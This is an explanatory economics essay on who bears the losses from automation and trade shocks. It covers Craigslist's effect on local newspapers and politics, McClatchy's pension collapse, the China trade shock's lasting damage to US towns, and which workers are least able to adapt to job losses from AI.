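Limits on withdrawals affect which savers bear a loss. Private loans rarely change hands, so a fund has to estimate what they are worth, and the IMF noted concern that accounting values did not yet reflect borrowers' weaker finances. Suppose a fund's accounts show $1,000 for each of 100 savers, but its loans are really worth $90,000. Split equally, the loss would be $100 each. If 20 savers withdraw first and receive their full $1,000, the other 80 share the remaining $70,000 and lose $125 each.

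A fund that limits withdrawals can prevent some of this transfer and avoid selling loans quickly at low prices, but savers then can't get at their money. This matters more to a retired couple who need the money for a care home than to a pension fund that had planned to leave it invested for years.

### Which owners gain from AI

The losses described so far are for companies whose customers might leave. Owners stand to gain when their company can use AI to do its own work more cheaply, much as telephone companies cut costs with automatic exchanges. Investors seem to have expected such gains at many companies when ChatGPT appeared. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) measured how exposed each US listed company's workforce was to generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than those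 in the less exposed ones. The results varied widely between and within industries, though, and share prices reflect what investors expected at the time, not AI's later effects.

US share valuations were still high in November 2026, partly because of enthusiasm about AI, but owning a little of every listed company protects an investor less than it appears to. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2020) presents a model in which part of the gain from new technology goes to the people who invent it. Inventors can't sell investors shares in ideas they haven't had yet. Shareholders therefore receive only some of the gains from an invention, but they bear the losses when it makes existing companies less valuable.

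Lenders have also put large sums into AI itself. Companies' borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to 樊. A pension fund may now hold both a loan to a software company that AI could put out of business and a bond that pays for the data centre where the AI runs. The loan may lose value if AI succeeds, and the bond may lose value if AI earns less than investors hope. The loss on the bond would be a cost of building too much rather than of replacing an old service.

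## Newspapers: losses to staff, owners and the public

Families who gave up the printed Britannica for Encarta or a home computer could still look things up. Newspapers' classified advertisers also found a cheaper substitute in Craigslist. But profits from those ads had paid for local reporting, and Craigslist did no reporting, so readers got less of it. People who had never bought a paper may have lost as well, because reporters had monitored how their towns were run.

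### How classified ads paid for reporting

A cross-subsidy uses profits from one product to cover the cost of another. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, report that US newspapers took in $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers in 2000. Classified ads brought in 40% of the advertising money, or about a third of total revenue. Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, puts classified ads at 30% of the average newspaper's revenue.

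Owners had a business reason to spend this money on reporting, because articles attracted readers and readers attracted advertisers. Suppose each subscriber pays $100 a year and brings in $450 of advertising, $180 of it classified. Those were roughly the national proportions in 2000. A reporter who costs $60,000 a year and keeps 120 people subscribing brings in $66,000, before printing and delivery costs. If the classified ads move to a website, she brings in only $44,400. The paper now saves money by dismissing her, although she still works just as well and her readers value her just as much.

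Her 120 readers could keep her in her job by each paying another $130 a year, but some would cancel instead. Even now, fewer than one in five Americans pays for news, according to Pew surveys cited in the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026).

Political reporting depended most on the subsidy. Butts explains that in-depth coverage of local politics cost much more to produce than sports or entertainment coverage, and that many readers didn't look for it.

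### What happened when Craigslist arrived

Craigslist began in San Francisco in 1995 and stayed in the Bay Area until 2000. It then expanded to 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Djourelova and colleagues used this gradual expansion to study more than 1,500 daily papers between 1995 and 2010. They compared papers in counties with and without a local Craigslist site, before and after the site opened. About 45% of the papers were in counties that had no local Craigslist site at any point in the study period.

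Craigslist does not appear to have chosen places where newspapers were already failing, which would have made the comparison misleading. It reached populous counties with good internet access sooner, but once the researchers allowed for both factors, a newspaper's circulation, staff numbers and reliance on classified ads did not predict when the site would arrive. Craigslist also published no news and made little effort to maximise its profits, so it had no obvious reason to target weak newspapers.

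The researchers also expected papers that relied heavily on classified ads to suffer more. They identified these as the papers that had a manager just for classified ads in 2000. Those papers printed about 35% more pages of classified ads than similar papers without such a manager.

After Craigslist arrived, the average paper cut 1.2 jobs, or about 6% of its listed staff. Papers with a classified-ads manager cut 14%. The figures come from an industry yearbook that listed only about 20 people per paper, so they probably leave out many junior reporters, press operators and delivery drivers. The number of pages hardly changed, which suggests that the remaining staff had more work.

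Editors who covered politics were especially likely to go, while sports and entertainment were largely unaffected. The papers then mentioned local politicians less often. The 2021 version of the study found a fall of around 30% in mentions of local members of Congress and candidates, but Butts's account of the final version gives 12% for candidates in local congressional races. The lower figure is probably safer. The 2021 version found no similar fall in coverage of national politicians, whereas Butts reports one.

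Circulation also fell sharply. The decline came mainly from readers who were interested in the news, though some people may have stopped buying the paper because they no longer needed its ads. In the final version of their study, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) found that the decline was especially large among readers with a strong interest in politics. They add in a summary on VoxEU that people did not make up for it with more online news, national papers, radio or television.

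Turnout in presidential and House elections did not change significantly, but fewer voters chose one party for president and another for Congress. More ideologically extreme candidates ran for Congress, and they did better than before. Djourelova and colleagues think that voters who know little about a local candidate rely on the party label. In a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, those voters may not realise that one of them is extreme.

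These results measure only Craigslist's effect, and may understate it because some people could post on a nearby city's site before their own county had one. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010, but the comparison excludes any part of that fall that hit all papers equally, such as much of the advertising lost to Google and Facebook. Craigslist had no significant effect on the number of papers during the study, so it cannot by itself explain why thousands have closed.

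### What advertisers gained

Someone who would have paid $40 to advertise a used car in the paper could post the ad on Craigslist for free. Most of that $40 was a transfer from the newspaper to the advertiser. The rest was a real saving, because nobody had to take the ad over the phone or print it. Society also gained from ads that people would never have paid for, such as one for an old sofa that a family would otherwise have thrown away.

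People who kept advertising in print also benefited. Seamans and Zhu (2014), cited by Djourelova and colleagues, found that papers charged less for classified ads after Craigslist arrived. Seamans and Zhu also found that subscription prices rose, which would mean readers bore a little of the papers' loss directly. Djourelova and colleagues found no significant change in subscription prices, so this cost to readers is less certain than the loss of coverage.

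Newspapers therefore had two kinds of buyer. Advertisers gained from automation because they paid less for a service at least as good as the old one, while readers lost because they paid about the same, or slightly more, for a worse paper.

### Newspaper jobs

US newspapers employed 365,460 people in 2005 and about 91,500 in 2024, according to the Courier-Herald, a local paper in Washington state. This 75% fall is far larger than the staff cuts that Djourelova and colleagues linked to Craigslist. *State of Local News Report* (Metzger, 2025) found that newspaper jobs fell another 7% in the latest year, and the number of journalists across all media fell at a similar rate.

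Moving newspapers online could save some newsroom jobs but few printing and delivery jobs. Print circulation has dropped by about 70% since 2005, and fewer than a fifth of US daily papers still print and deliver seven days a week. A press operator's skills are also hard to use elsewhere if every nearby paper is cutting back at the same time. A reporter can use her writing skills in public relations, but her knowledge of one town's council will be worth little there.

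The long-run fall was about 7% a year, slow enough that retirements and resignations could in principle have absorbed much of it. But a gradual decline across an industry can still mean sudden layoffs at individual workplaces. The Blade, a daily paper in Toledo, Ohio, plans to stop publishing on December 31, 2026 and lay off 116 people over the following two weeks, according to Editor & Publisher's *Toledo Blade files notice of Dec. 31 closure* (2026). Its staff could face losses like those of the Pennsylvania workers after their mass layoffs.

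### Owners and pensioners at McClatchy

The newspaper chain McClatchy filed for bankruptcy in February 2020. Its shares had peaked at more than $700 in 2004 and had fallen to 75 cents. Poynter (2020), a journalism institute, reported that shareholders would lose even that remaining value, including the McClatchy family, which had controlled the company for 163 years.

Falling revenue and unmanageable debt both contributed to the company's problems. The hedge fund Chatham Asset Management, which held nearly all of the debt, bought the company that August and kept the papers running.

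Pension obligations made McClatchy's decline more expensive. The company froze its pension plan in 2009 but still owed workers the benefits they had already earned. By the time of its bankruptcy, it had ten pensioners for every active employee, its chairman said in a post that Poynter quoted. A shrinking company has to cover any pension shortfall from its current earnings, even though the pensions were earned when it employed more people. McClatchy owed the plan $124 million in 2020. It had asked the IRS to waive three years of payments, but Bloomberg Law reported that the IRS refused.

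The sale left no company to support the plan, so the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal agency that insures private pensions, took it over. The plan had about $1.3 billion in assets and owed $2.3 billion, a shortfall of $1 billion, or roughly $42,000 for each of its 24,000 members.

PBGC pays pensions only up to legal limits, so any members owed more than that lost the excess. The agency is funded by insurance premiums, investment income and whatever it can recover from failed plans and their sponsors, not by taxpayers. Much of McClatchy's shortfall could therefore fall on other employers that offer pensions, most of them outside the newspaper industry. Those employers might then pay their own staff a little less.

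At the start of 2020, McClatchy also stopped paying some former executives the extra pensions they had received on top of the ordinary plan. Poynter (2021) reported that these executives had to join the many suppliers whom the bankruptcy settlement promised to repay only in part.

Deals made before a bankruptcy can also change who bears the loss. In 2018, the hedge fund Chatham owned most of McClatchy's unsecured bonds and helped provide the company with a new loan. A government agency later raised concerns that Chatham's dealings with McClatchy had disadvantaged pensioners, according to Bloomberg Law's *McClatchy Bankruptcy Begins With Call to Probe Hedge Fund Deals* (2020).

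Large newspaper companies are still losing money, but they are responsible for few of the recent closures. Editor & Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026) reported that USA TODAY's publisher had a net loss of $4.6 million in its third quarter. Fischer (2026), in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, reported that the ten largest companies accounted for less than 10% of closures in the past year, midsize private chains for more than 40%, and smaller independent owners for about a third.

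A small owner's loss can be easy to overlook because it may not involve bankruptcy. The Wasatch Wave in Utah closed in 2025, after 136 years, when its long-time owners retired. If owners hoped to fund their retirement by selling their paper but couldn't find a buyer, they would lose much of their savings even if they had never missed a loan payment.

### People who never bought a paper

Suppose a local paper reveals that a town pays its road contractor $200,000 a year too much, and the council hires a cheaper one. All the town's taxpayers benefit, including those who never read the paper, but the paper might sell only a few hundred extra copies. If it had closed before running the story, the town would have kept overpaying, and nobody would have counted the $200,000 as a cost of the closure.

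This loss is an externality, meaning it falls on people who were not workers, owners or buyers in the old industry. Externalities are easy to leave out when adding up the gains and losses from automation, because outsiders have no lost wages or share price to measure. In the tax-preparation example, society gained $50 million a year. If the old firms had also prevented $60 million of fraud a year that the AI service missed, society would have lost $10 million a year instead.

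The best-known monetary estimate of such a loss comes from *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020), which found that US local governments paid about 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a newspaper closed. At 0.1 points, a county that borrows $50 million pays an extra $50,000 a year. Government wages and deficits also rose after closures, which fits the paper's explanation that officials spend less carefully when no reporter is watching.

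The extra interest taxpayers pay does not necessarily leave lenders better off, because it may only cover a higher risk of default or the cost of checking a county's accounts without help from the local press.

The main objection is that a town's economic decline may cause both the closure of its paper and the rise in its borrowing costs. As shops close, the paper sells fewer ads and the town collects less tax. Counties without local news are poorer than average. Metzger puts their median household income at $61,595, compared with $77,719 nationally, and their poverty rate at 16.4%, compared with 12.5%.

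Gao, Lee and Murphy controlled for local decline by comparing counties that lost a paper with similar counties nearby. This accounts for decline that shows up in the statistics, but lenders and publishers might both have heard that the main employer was about to leave well before the data showed it. A local government can also cause a closure. The Aurelia Star in Iowa shut in 2025 after county supervisors voted not to place public notices in it.

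Closures that follow an owner's retirement might make a better test, since publishers grow old in thriving towns as well as struggling ones. The test would still be imperfect, because a publisher in a thriving town is more likely to find a buyer.

The evidence on elections avoids most of this problem, because the timing of Craigslist's arrival did not depend on the condition of local papers. The effects on elections are harder to value, though. Voters who prefer the more extreme candidates presumably welcomed their success. It is easier to agree that voters lost something by knowing less about the candidates.

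### How many papers are left

About 5,400 US newspapers remained in 2026, including nearly 900 dailies, according to the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. That is 40% fewer than the nearly 9,000 in 2004. The number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 to 238, the biggest one-year increase in at least five years.

The project counted 170 papers that closed or merged, up from 148 in the previous report. Fischer describes this as a rise of about 15% in the pace of losses. But the new count covers July 2025 to August 2026, which could be as long as 14 months, so some of the increase may come from counting over a longer period.

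Recent closures also have causes unrelated to advertising. Newsprint prices rose by nearly 18% over the past year, about five times as fast as prices in general, partly because US mills had closed or switched to other products. By April 2026, only one US producer was left. The mills probably left because papers were printing fewer copies. If so, the industry's decline has made printing more expensive for the surviving papers.

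New outlets have not replaced the old ones where people most need them. About 300 have opened in the past five years, mostly online, but Metzger found that over 90% of digital-only local news sites were in metropolitan counties. Rural areas are harder to serve because they have fewer potential subscribers and donors. A 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois had almost no local journalism left after this year's closures. A non-profit news service started there in October 2026 with a $100,000 grant, enough to pay for one or two full-time reporters.

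### Whether AI could cut off similar subsidies

AI could cause a loss of this kind only if it took over a profitable service that pays for something nobody else would fund. Such subsidies are uncommon in industries with strong competition. A local paper could charge far more for a classified ad than it cost to print because the paper was often the only way to reach most of the town. If five papers had competed for the same ads, prices would have been lower and less money would have been left for reporting.

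Traffic to local newspapers' websites has dropped by 50%, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). In 2025, Metzger named AI and changes to online search among the reasons news organisations were losing readers and revenue. Someone who gets an answer from an AI model may never open the article it came from or see the ads beside it.

Unlike Craigslist, an AI company may need reporters to keep producing news for its model to use, which gives it a reason to pay publishers. But if competitors can use the same facts without paying, each company may prefer to let the others fund the reporting. AI might also make some reporting cheaper, for example by transcribing council meetings, whereas Craigslist did nothing to reduce newsroom costs.

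Other services exposed to AI may have weaker versions of the same subsidy. The examples below are inferred from how these businesses earn money, and nobody has yet measured such losses from AI.

| Service that AI might take over | What it may help pay for | Difference from newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal document review | Training for junior lawyers | Law firms will need experienced lawyers later, so they have a reason to keep training them |
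| Large introductory university courses | Research and small specialist courses | Students also pay for a degree, and governments fund some research directly |
| Paid help with free software | Upkeep of the software | Companies that depend on the software can pay for its upkeep, and AI may make it cheaper |

Universities are probably the closest match to newspapers. A lecture course with 300 students costs little per student to teach, so its fees can help fund research that benefits people who never attended the university. If students learned the same material from an AI tutor and paid only for exams, the research would lose some of its funding. But universities or employers would first have to accept AI tutoring in place of the course, and students who want the degree may have to keep paying for the course.

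A law firm that trains someone risks losing them to a competitor. Clients have often covered part of the cost of that training by paying for junior lawyers' time on routine work. If AI does that work, a firm might train fewer people and hope to hire experienced lawyers from elsewhere, which can't work if every firm does it. The losers would include future clients as well as graduates who never get a first job.

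Some services protect outsiders without any cross-subsidy. Companies pay for their own audits, which investors rely on, but the law requires many companies to buy one, so cheaper bookkeeping would not remove the money for audits. Customer support does not seem to have such a subsidy either. A bank pays a contractor to answer its customers' calls, and the fee rarely funds anything the wider public relies on.

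## Places and people after the China trade shock

When a town's main factory closes, the loss spreads beyond the people who worked there. Shops lose customers, houses become harder to sell, and the town collects less tax. Economists have studied these effects closely in the American towns that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, an episode they call the China trade shock. The shock involved goods rather than services and had little to do with AI, but it shows what can happen when a few places lose many jobs quickly.

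### What economists expected

China began opening up to foreign trade and investment on a large scale in 1992 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the US market for manufactured goods rose from 2% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007, then levelled off.

Before 2000, most economists expected the losses from this kind of trade to be spread across many workers. If furniture factories closed in North Carolina, their workers would move to other industries or cities and compete with people who had similar skills, and pay would fall slightly across the country. A $100 million loss might then cost ten million workers $10 each, instead of costing 10,000 furniture workers $10,000 each.

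However, Jacobson and colleagues had shown in 1993 that workers could lose a large part of their pay for years after a mass layoff, and other research had found that less-educated workers rarely left a place when its economy declined.

### Measuring a town's exposure

Economists usually study the China shock by comparing commuting zones, which are groups of US counties where most residents both live and work. They calculate each zone's exposure from the industries it had at the start:

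exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in Chinese imports as a percentage of the US market for its products)

Suppose two towns each have 10,000 jobs, 3,000 of them in factories. In the first, 2,000 factory workers make furniture and 1,000 process food. In the second, all 3,000 process food. Chinese imports then rise by 20% of the US furniture market but only 1% of the food market. The first town's exposure is 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1 points, and the second's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points. The towns depend equally on factories, so comparing them can separate the effect of Chinese imports from the general decline of manufacturing.

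Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, or because its US makers are failing for some other reason. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) therefore uses only the part of the increase that can be predicted from China's exports to eight other rich countries. If Chinese furniture sold better in Denmark and Australia too, the cause was probably in China. With this method, the effects of a new technology that hurt the same industries in every rich country could still be mistaken for the effects of Chinese imports. But the zones most exposed to automation were mostly not the ones most exposed to Chinese imports, so automation is unlikely to explain the results.

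### Losses that lasted until 2019

Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that Chinese competition had reduced manufacturing employment by 1.54 percentage points of the working-age population by 2019, which was 55% of the actual decline. Overall employment relative to population fell by about 86% as much as manufacturing employment did. In a zone with 100,000 people of working age, this would mean 1,540 fewer factory jobs and about 1,320 fewer jobs in total. The 86% is the midpoint between 97% in official job counts and 74% in household surveys, so other industries may have made up for a quarter of the loss or almost none of it.

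The effect on factory jobs kept growing for several years after Chinese imports levelled off in about 2010. Places with few graduates did worst. For each percentage point of exposure to Chinese imports, factory employment in these places fell by 1.7 points and total employment by 2.5 points, so other local employers were cutting jobs too. In places with more graduates, the share of people in work eventually rose, largely because many working-age residents had left.

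North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% of commuting zones in the country most exposed to the China trade shock. But in 2000, 43% of working-age people in North Hickory had a factory job, compared with 17% in Raleigh-Cary, and only 16% had a degree, compared with 34% in Raleigh-Cary.

The decline of coal mining suggests that job losses can do such lasting damage outside manufacturing and without Chinese competition. US coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. In 2006, the areas that had depended most on coal still had lower employment rates, and their working-age population did not clearly fall until the 2010s. Places hit hard by the 2007–09 recession recovered more of their lost employment, perhaps because much of the demand for what they produced came back.

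### Who got the new jobs

The 2021 study compared jobs with population but did not follow individual workers. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which the same three economists wrote with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, links employer records with census and tax data for 43 states. With these data, the economists could see whether the people who lost factory jobs were the ones who later found work in hospitals or shops.

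The table shows their estimates of the changes in a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average, which is high but not extreme, relative to a zone with average exposure. The first three rows are percentages of the working-age population in 2000, and the last is the change in the share of the current working-age population with a job.

| Relative change since 2000, percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
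|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The more exposed places lost about one in seven of their manufacturing jobs by 2019 but gained more than twice as many jobs in other industries. Over half of the new jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. The recovery took more than ten years to begin, and much of it came after 2014.

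Most of the new jobs went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 or to immigrants taking their first job in the United States. Women accounted for almost three-quarters of the net increase in jobs, and graduates for nearly all of it. Jobs paying no more than the lowest-paid third of American workers had earned in 2000 made up 62% of the increase. More than 80% of the lost factory jobs had paid better than that.

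More than half of the decline in manufacturing employment by 2019 came from lost openings for young people who would otherwise have gone into factory work. Many of them apparently found other jobs, like the young women who would once have become telephone operators. But those who would have entered factories without a degree lost a good chance of above-average pay.

The two studies disagree about population. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that exposed places had lost some immigrants and adults aged 25 to 39. Autor and colleagues found that the working-age population of exposed places had grown by about 5% relative to other places, or 3% after allowing for earlier differences in population. The 2021 study adjusted for more of the initial differences between places, including their shares of immigrants and graduates, which may explain some of the disagreement. The rebound in total jobs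 is therefore less certain than the loss of factory jobs, which both studies found.

### How jobs can increase while the employment rate falls

A town's employment rate falls if its working-age population grows faster than its number of jobs. Suppose a town has 10,000 working-age residents, of whom 7,500 have jobs. It loses 140 factory jobs and gains 350 others, so employment rises to 7,710, while its working-age population grows to 10,420. The town now has 210 more people working and 210 more without work, so its employment rate has fallen from 75% to 74%.

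These numbers roughly match the 2019 estimates. The one-percentage-point fall in the employment rate is not statistically significant by then, although the larger fall in 2010 is.

A town could have more jobs than before its factories closed, even though former factory workers found it harder to get a good one. A government that looked only at the number of jobs might conclude that the town no longer needed help.

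### What happened to the factory workers

In 2010, people who had worked in factories in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to have a job if they came from a more exposed zone. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, so the records do not support the idea that the extra people without jobs that year were former factory workers.

The 2019 figure leaves out everyone who was over 45 in 2000, because the study stopped counting people when they turned 65. More than half of factory workers were 40 or older in 2000, so many of the people with the most to lose are missing.

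Workers who found new jobs also did not always earn as much as before. Factory workers from more exposed zones were 2.5 percentage points more likely to end up in another local industry, which usually paid less. Those who had started with low or middle pay became less likely to move up into the best-paid third of jobs. In the middle group, this was true even of people who stayed in local manufacturing. The working-paper version of *Places versus People* concluded that the original workers had not fully recovered their lost earnings.

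These effects look much smaller than the Pennsylvania workers' losses, partly because the averages include many people who were never laid off.

A few workers did get their old jobs back. Faribault Mill in Minnesota closed in 2009 after making blankets for 144 years. *Old jobs, new jobs* (McKay, 2025) reports that investors bought it two years later and went door to door asking former employees what the machines did, then offered them work. The employees' knowledge was still valuable to whoever owned the machines, though it had been worth little to other employers.

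### Why so few people moved away

Workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere, the opposite of what economists had expected. By 2019, departures to jobs in other zones had fallen by about 0.3% of the initial working-age population, and arrivals by about 0.6%. The shock therefore reduced the local workforce by discouraging people from moving in.

Family and friends are one likely reason for staying, and housing costs are another. McKay reports that house prices in the cities of north-east Ohio rose by 8% between 2001 and 2008, compared with 44% nationally. Suppose a homeowner there had a $150,000 house in 2001, when a similar house in another state cost the same. At those rates, hers would be worth $162,000 by 2008 and the other $216,000. She would need an extra $54,000 to move, possibly just after losing her job.

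A tenant faces a similar problem, because cheap rent at home makes it easier to live on lower pay. Places with similar industries may also have been losing jobs then, so a furniture worker would have had fewer towns where her experience was useful. Autor and colleagues could not test which of these reasons mattered most.

### House prices, local budgets and families

Falling demand for housing moves part of the loss from workers to property owners. Someone who arrives after the factories close may earn less than she would have before, but she also pays less for a house. A worker who bought a house before the closures can lose both pay and savings. The next buyer gains part of what the owner loses on the house.

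Lower property values also reduce local tax revenue. Suppose a town collects $20 million a year from property tax to pay for its schools, and property values fall by 10%. If the tax rate stays the same, the schools lose $2 million a year. If the town raises the rate to make up the difference, property owners pay for it, including retired people who never worked in a factory. Feler and Senses (2017), whom Autor, Dorn and Hanson cite, found that Chinese competition reduced house values and property tax revenue. They also found that exposed places cut back on public services, which could make it harder to attract new employers.

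Job cuts can spread to local suppliers. A furniture factory buys timber, screws and glue, often from nearby firms. Acemoglu and colleagues found that industries lost jobs when their customers faced Chinese competition. Falling house prices may also make it harder to start a small business, because many owners borrow against their homes.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that income per person grew by about 1.8 percentage points less between 2000 and 2019 in a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of trade exposure, weighted by population, than in one at the 25th. Government payments rose, but offset only a little of this loss. Most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve people who have retired or can't work because of a disability. Spending on programmes for poor households hardly rose. Federal taxpayers therefore bore part of the loss, mostly by supporting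 people who had left work for good.

This federal money might help explain the later growth in hospital jobs. Autor and colleagues suggest that as factory workers stayed and grew old, Medicare paid for more of their care, and local hospitals then hired younger workers, whose children needed teachers. The researchers have not tested this explanation, but it fits the growth they found in the numbers of elderly people and children.

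More exposed places also had larger increases in the share of children living in poverty or with a single parent. Deaths from drugs and alcohol rose too, especially among young men. Most of this research covers the years up to 2007, so it is unclear whether the harm to health and family life lasted as long as the loss of factory jobs, or how it affected the children as adults.

### Cheaper goods for everyone

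People in North Hickory could buy cheaper Chinese goods just like everyone else. Whether the average resident of an exposed place ended up worse off depends on how much these lower prices were worth. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared their estimates of local income losses with three possible figures for the national gain:

| Assumed gain from trade with China, % of income | Commuting zones worse off, out of 722 | Share of US population living there |
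|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44 | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25 | 82 | 6.3% |

The lowest figure comes from trade models, and the middle one is that figure doubled. The highest uses Jaravel and Sager's estimate of how much Chinese imports reduced American consumer prices. A similar study in Britain found an effect about half as large. The number of losing places is also uncertain because the estimate of lost income by 2019 falls just short of statistical significance.

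Even by the highest figure, more than one in twenty Americans lived in a place that lost on average. Individual gains and losses also varied within commuting zones. A pensioner in North Hickory with a fixed income and no house to sell might have gained, while a factory worker in a place that gained overall might have lost her job. If lower prices save $625 for a household that spends $50,000 a year, 16 such households together gain as much as one worker loses when her pay drops by $10,000.

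### Limits of comparing places

Because these studies compare places, they miss any effect common to all of them, such as jobs created when cheap Chinese parts helped manufacturers across the country or when consumers spent their savings on more services. The claim that China explains 55% of the manufacturing decline also assumes that a place with no exposure would have been unaffected. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the study, distinguished the shock's contribution to the national decline of manufacturing from the lasting damage to the most exposed communities, for which the evidence is stronger.

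Estimates of the national effect on jobs vary widely. The economist Michael Waugh, whose work McKay describes, estimated that the China shock increased US employment by about 1.5 million and total consumption by about 1%. McKay also cites a 2018 study in which industries that bought supplies from China gained more jobs than Chinese competition destroyed. But Acemoglu and colleagues found little change in employment in industries whose suppliers faced Chinese competition.

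These results could all be compatible with severe local losses. Hanson told Brookings that nothing in the 2021 paper challenges the idea that free trade raises national output. A country can gain 1.5 million jobs while a furniture town loses 5,000, and the town's workers may not be able to do the new jobs or live near them.

### Countries that exported more

Between 2000 and 2012, yearly US imports of Chinese manufactured goods rose by $292 billion, while US exports of manufactured goods to China rose by $71 billion. German exports to China, especially cars and machine tools, grew along with imports. German regions that competed with Chinese goods lost jobs, but regions that exported to China gained them, so the country lost fewer manufacturing jobs overall.

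In Japan, even areas that specialised in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs. Many of those imports were parts that Japanese factories used in their products, which made the factories more competitive.

A place can also lose service income without an obvious fall in employment. In November 2025, China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan, and the number of Chinese visitors halved. *Trade Tensions Meet the Gig Economy* (2026) examined job postings on Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts. Advertised pay fell in the areas that had depended most on Chinese visitors, particularly at the times of day when hotels and shops hire, but neither the number of shifts nor employment clearly changed.

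Pay could change quickly because employers on the platform set a new wage for every shift. Kurmann and colleagues found the reverse when fewer Canadians visited the United States. Affected areas lost jobs, but hourly wages did not change significantly. If AI takes customers from a town whose workers are mostly freelancers or paid by the shift, much of the loss may therefore appear in their pay, and employment figures alone would not show it.

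## Which regions and countries depend on exposed services

Chinese competition hurt North Hickory so badly because 43% of its working-age residents had factory jobs. AI could do similar damage to a place that relies as heavily on jobs it automates. Few American cities seem to rely that heavily on such work, because office jobs exist almost everywhere and many of the most exposed ones are in large cities with many kinds of employers. The Philippines looks more vulnerable. About 1.9 million people there work in outsourcing, most of them handling calls or office work for foreign companies.

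### Why large cities might cope better than factory towns

Manning and Aguirre found that workers in AI-exposed occupations tend to live in areas with more jobs per square mile. An insurance analyst who loses her job in Chicago can apply to hundreds of employers without moving, which a furniture worker in North Hickory could not do.

Two studies that Manning and Aguirre cite suggest that where displaced workers live matters a good deal. Moretti and Yi found that people who lost their jobs when a firm closed did better in larger labour markets, especially graduates and people with specialised skills. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues found that displaced workers lost substantially more pay in sparsely populated areas, even after allowing for differences between workers and between workplaces.

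These studies followed closures and layoffs at particular firms, when other employers could still hire. A city's mix of industries protects it less if its hospitals, banks and universities all cut the same office jobs within a few years.

### Towns with one large office employer

Figures for whole cities or regions can also hide towns that would lose heavily. A company can answer its calls from almost anywhere, so it has a reason to choose a town with cheap rent and few competing employers. Suppose a call centre employs 1,200 people in a town with 8,000 jobs, in a commuting zone with 100,000 jobs. If AI replaced the whole centre, the town would lose 15% of its jobs, but economists comparing commuting zones would record a loss of only 1.2%.

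The town's former call-centre workers could look for jobs elsewhere in the zone if they could afford the commute. Its shopkeepers and homeowners would find the loss harder to avoid.

### An index of how well workers could adapt

Manning and Aguirre's estimates of how well workers could cope with job loss come from an adaptive-capacity index, which combines four measures. Savings are the median wealth of people in the occupation, not counting homes, businesses or vehicles and after subtracting unsecured debts. Density is the number of jobs per square mile in the areas where those people work. Age is the share of them who are 55 or over, which lowers the score. The fourth measure, transferability, compares the occupation's skills with those of every other occupation:

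transferability = sum of (jobs × (1 + projected growth) × similarity of skills) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + projected growth))

Suppose a clerk could move to only two occupations, each with 100,000 jobs. One has a skill similarity to her own job of 0.9 out of 1 but will shrink by 10%. The other has a similarity of 0.5 and will grow by 10%. Her transferability is (90,000 × 0.9 + 110,000 × 0.5) ÷ 200,000 = 0.68.

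If both occupations then lost half their jobs, her score would still be 0.68, because the formula measures how similar other jobs are on average, not how many there are. The growth rates are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' cautious projections.

Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations. A score of 0.75 means the average worker in an occupation is better placed than 75% of US workers.

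### The 3.3 million workers in the weakest position

The version of the index that Manning and Aguirre published as a book chapter in 2026 covers 300 occupations that employ 92% of US workers. It puts 34.7 million people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 23.9 million have above-median capacity to adapt, 3.3 million are poorly placed to adapt, and the other 7.5 million fall in between.

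The 3.3 million mostly have clerical, administrative support and assistance jobs. In their January working paper, Manning and Aguirre had used 356 occupations and put this group at 6.1 million, nearly twice as many. Their results for individual occupations and places describe that larger group:

| Occupation | Workers | Adaptive-capacity score |
|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 0.22 |
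| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 0.14 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 0.23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 0.24 |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 0.11 |
| Five smaller occupations | 431,000 | 0.03 to 0.18 |

General office clerks make up 2.5 million of the 6.1 million, and their score of 0.22 is only just inside the bottom quarter. Tax preparers, who score 0.30, are just outside it. A small change in method could move all the office clerks out of the group, so the total is much less certain than the finding that clerical workers are the worst placed.

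About 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Many male-dominated occupations whose workers have low capacity to adapt, such as some manual work, are less exposed to AI.

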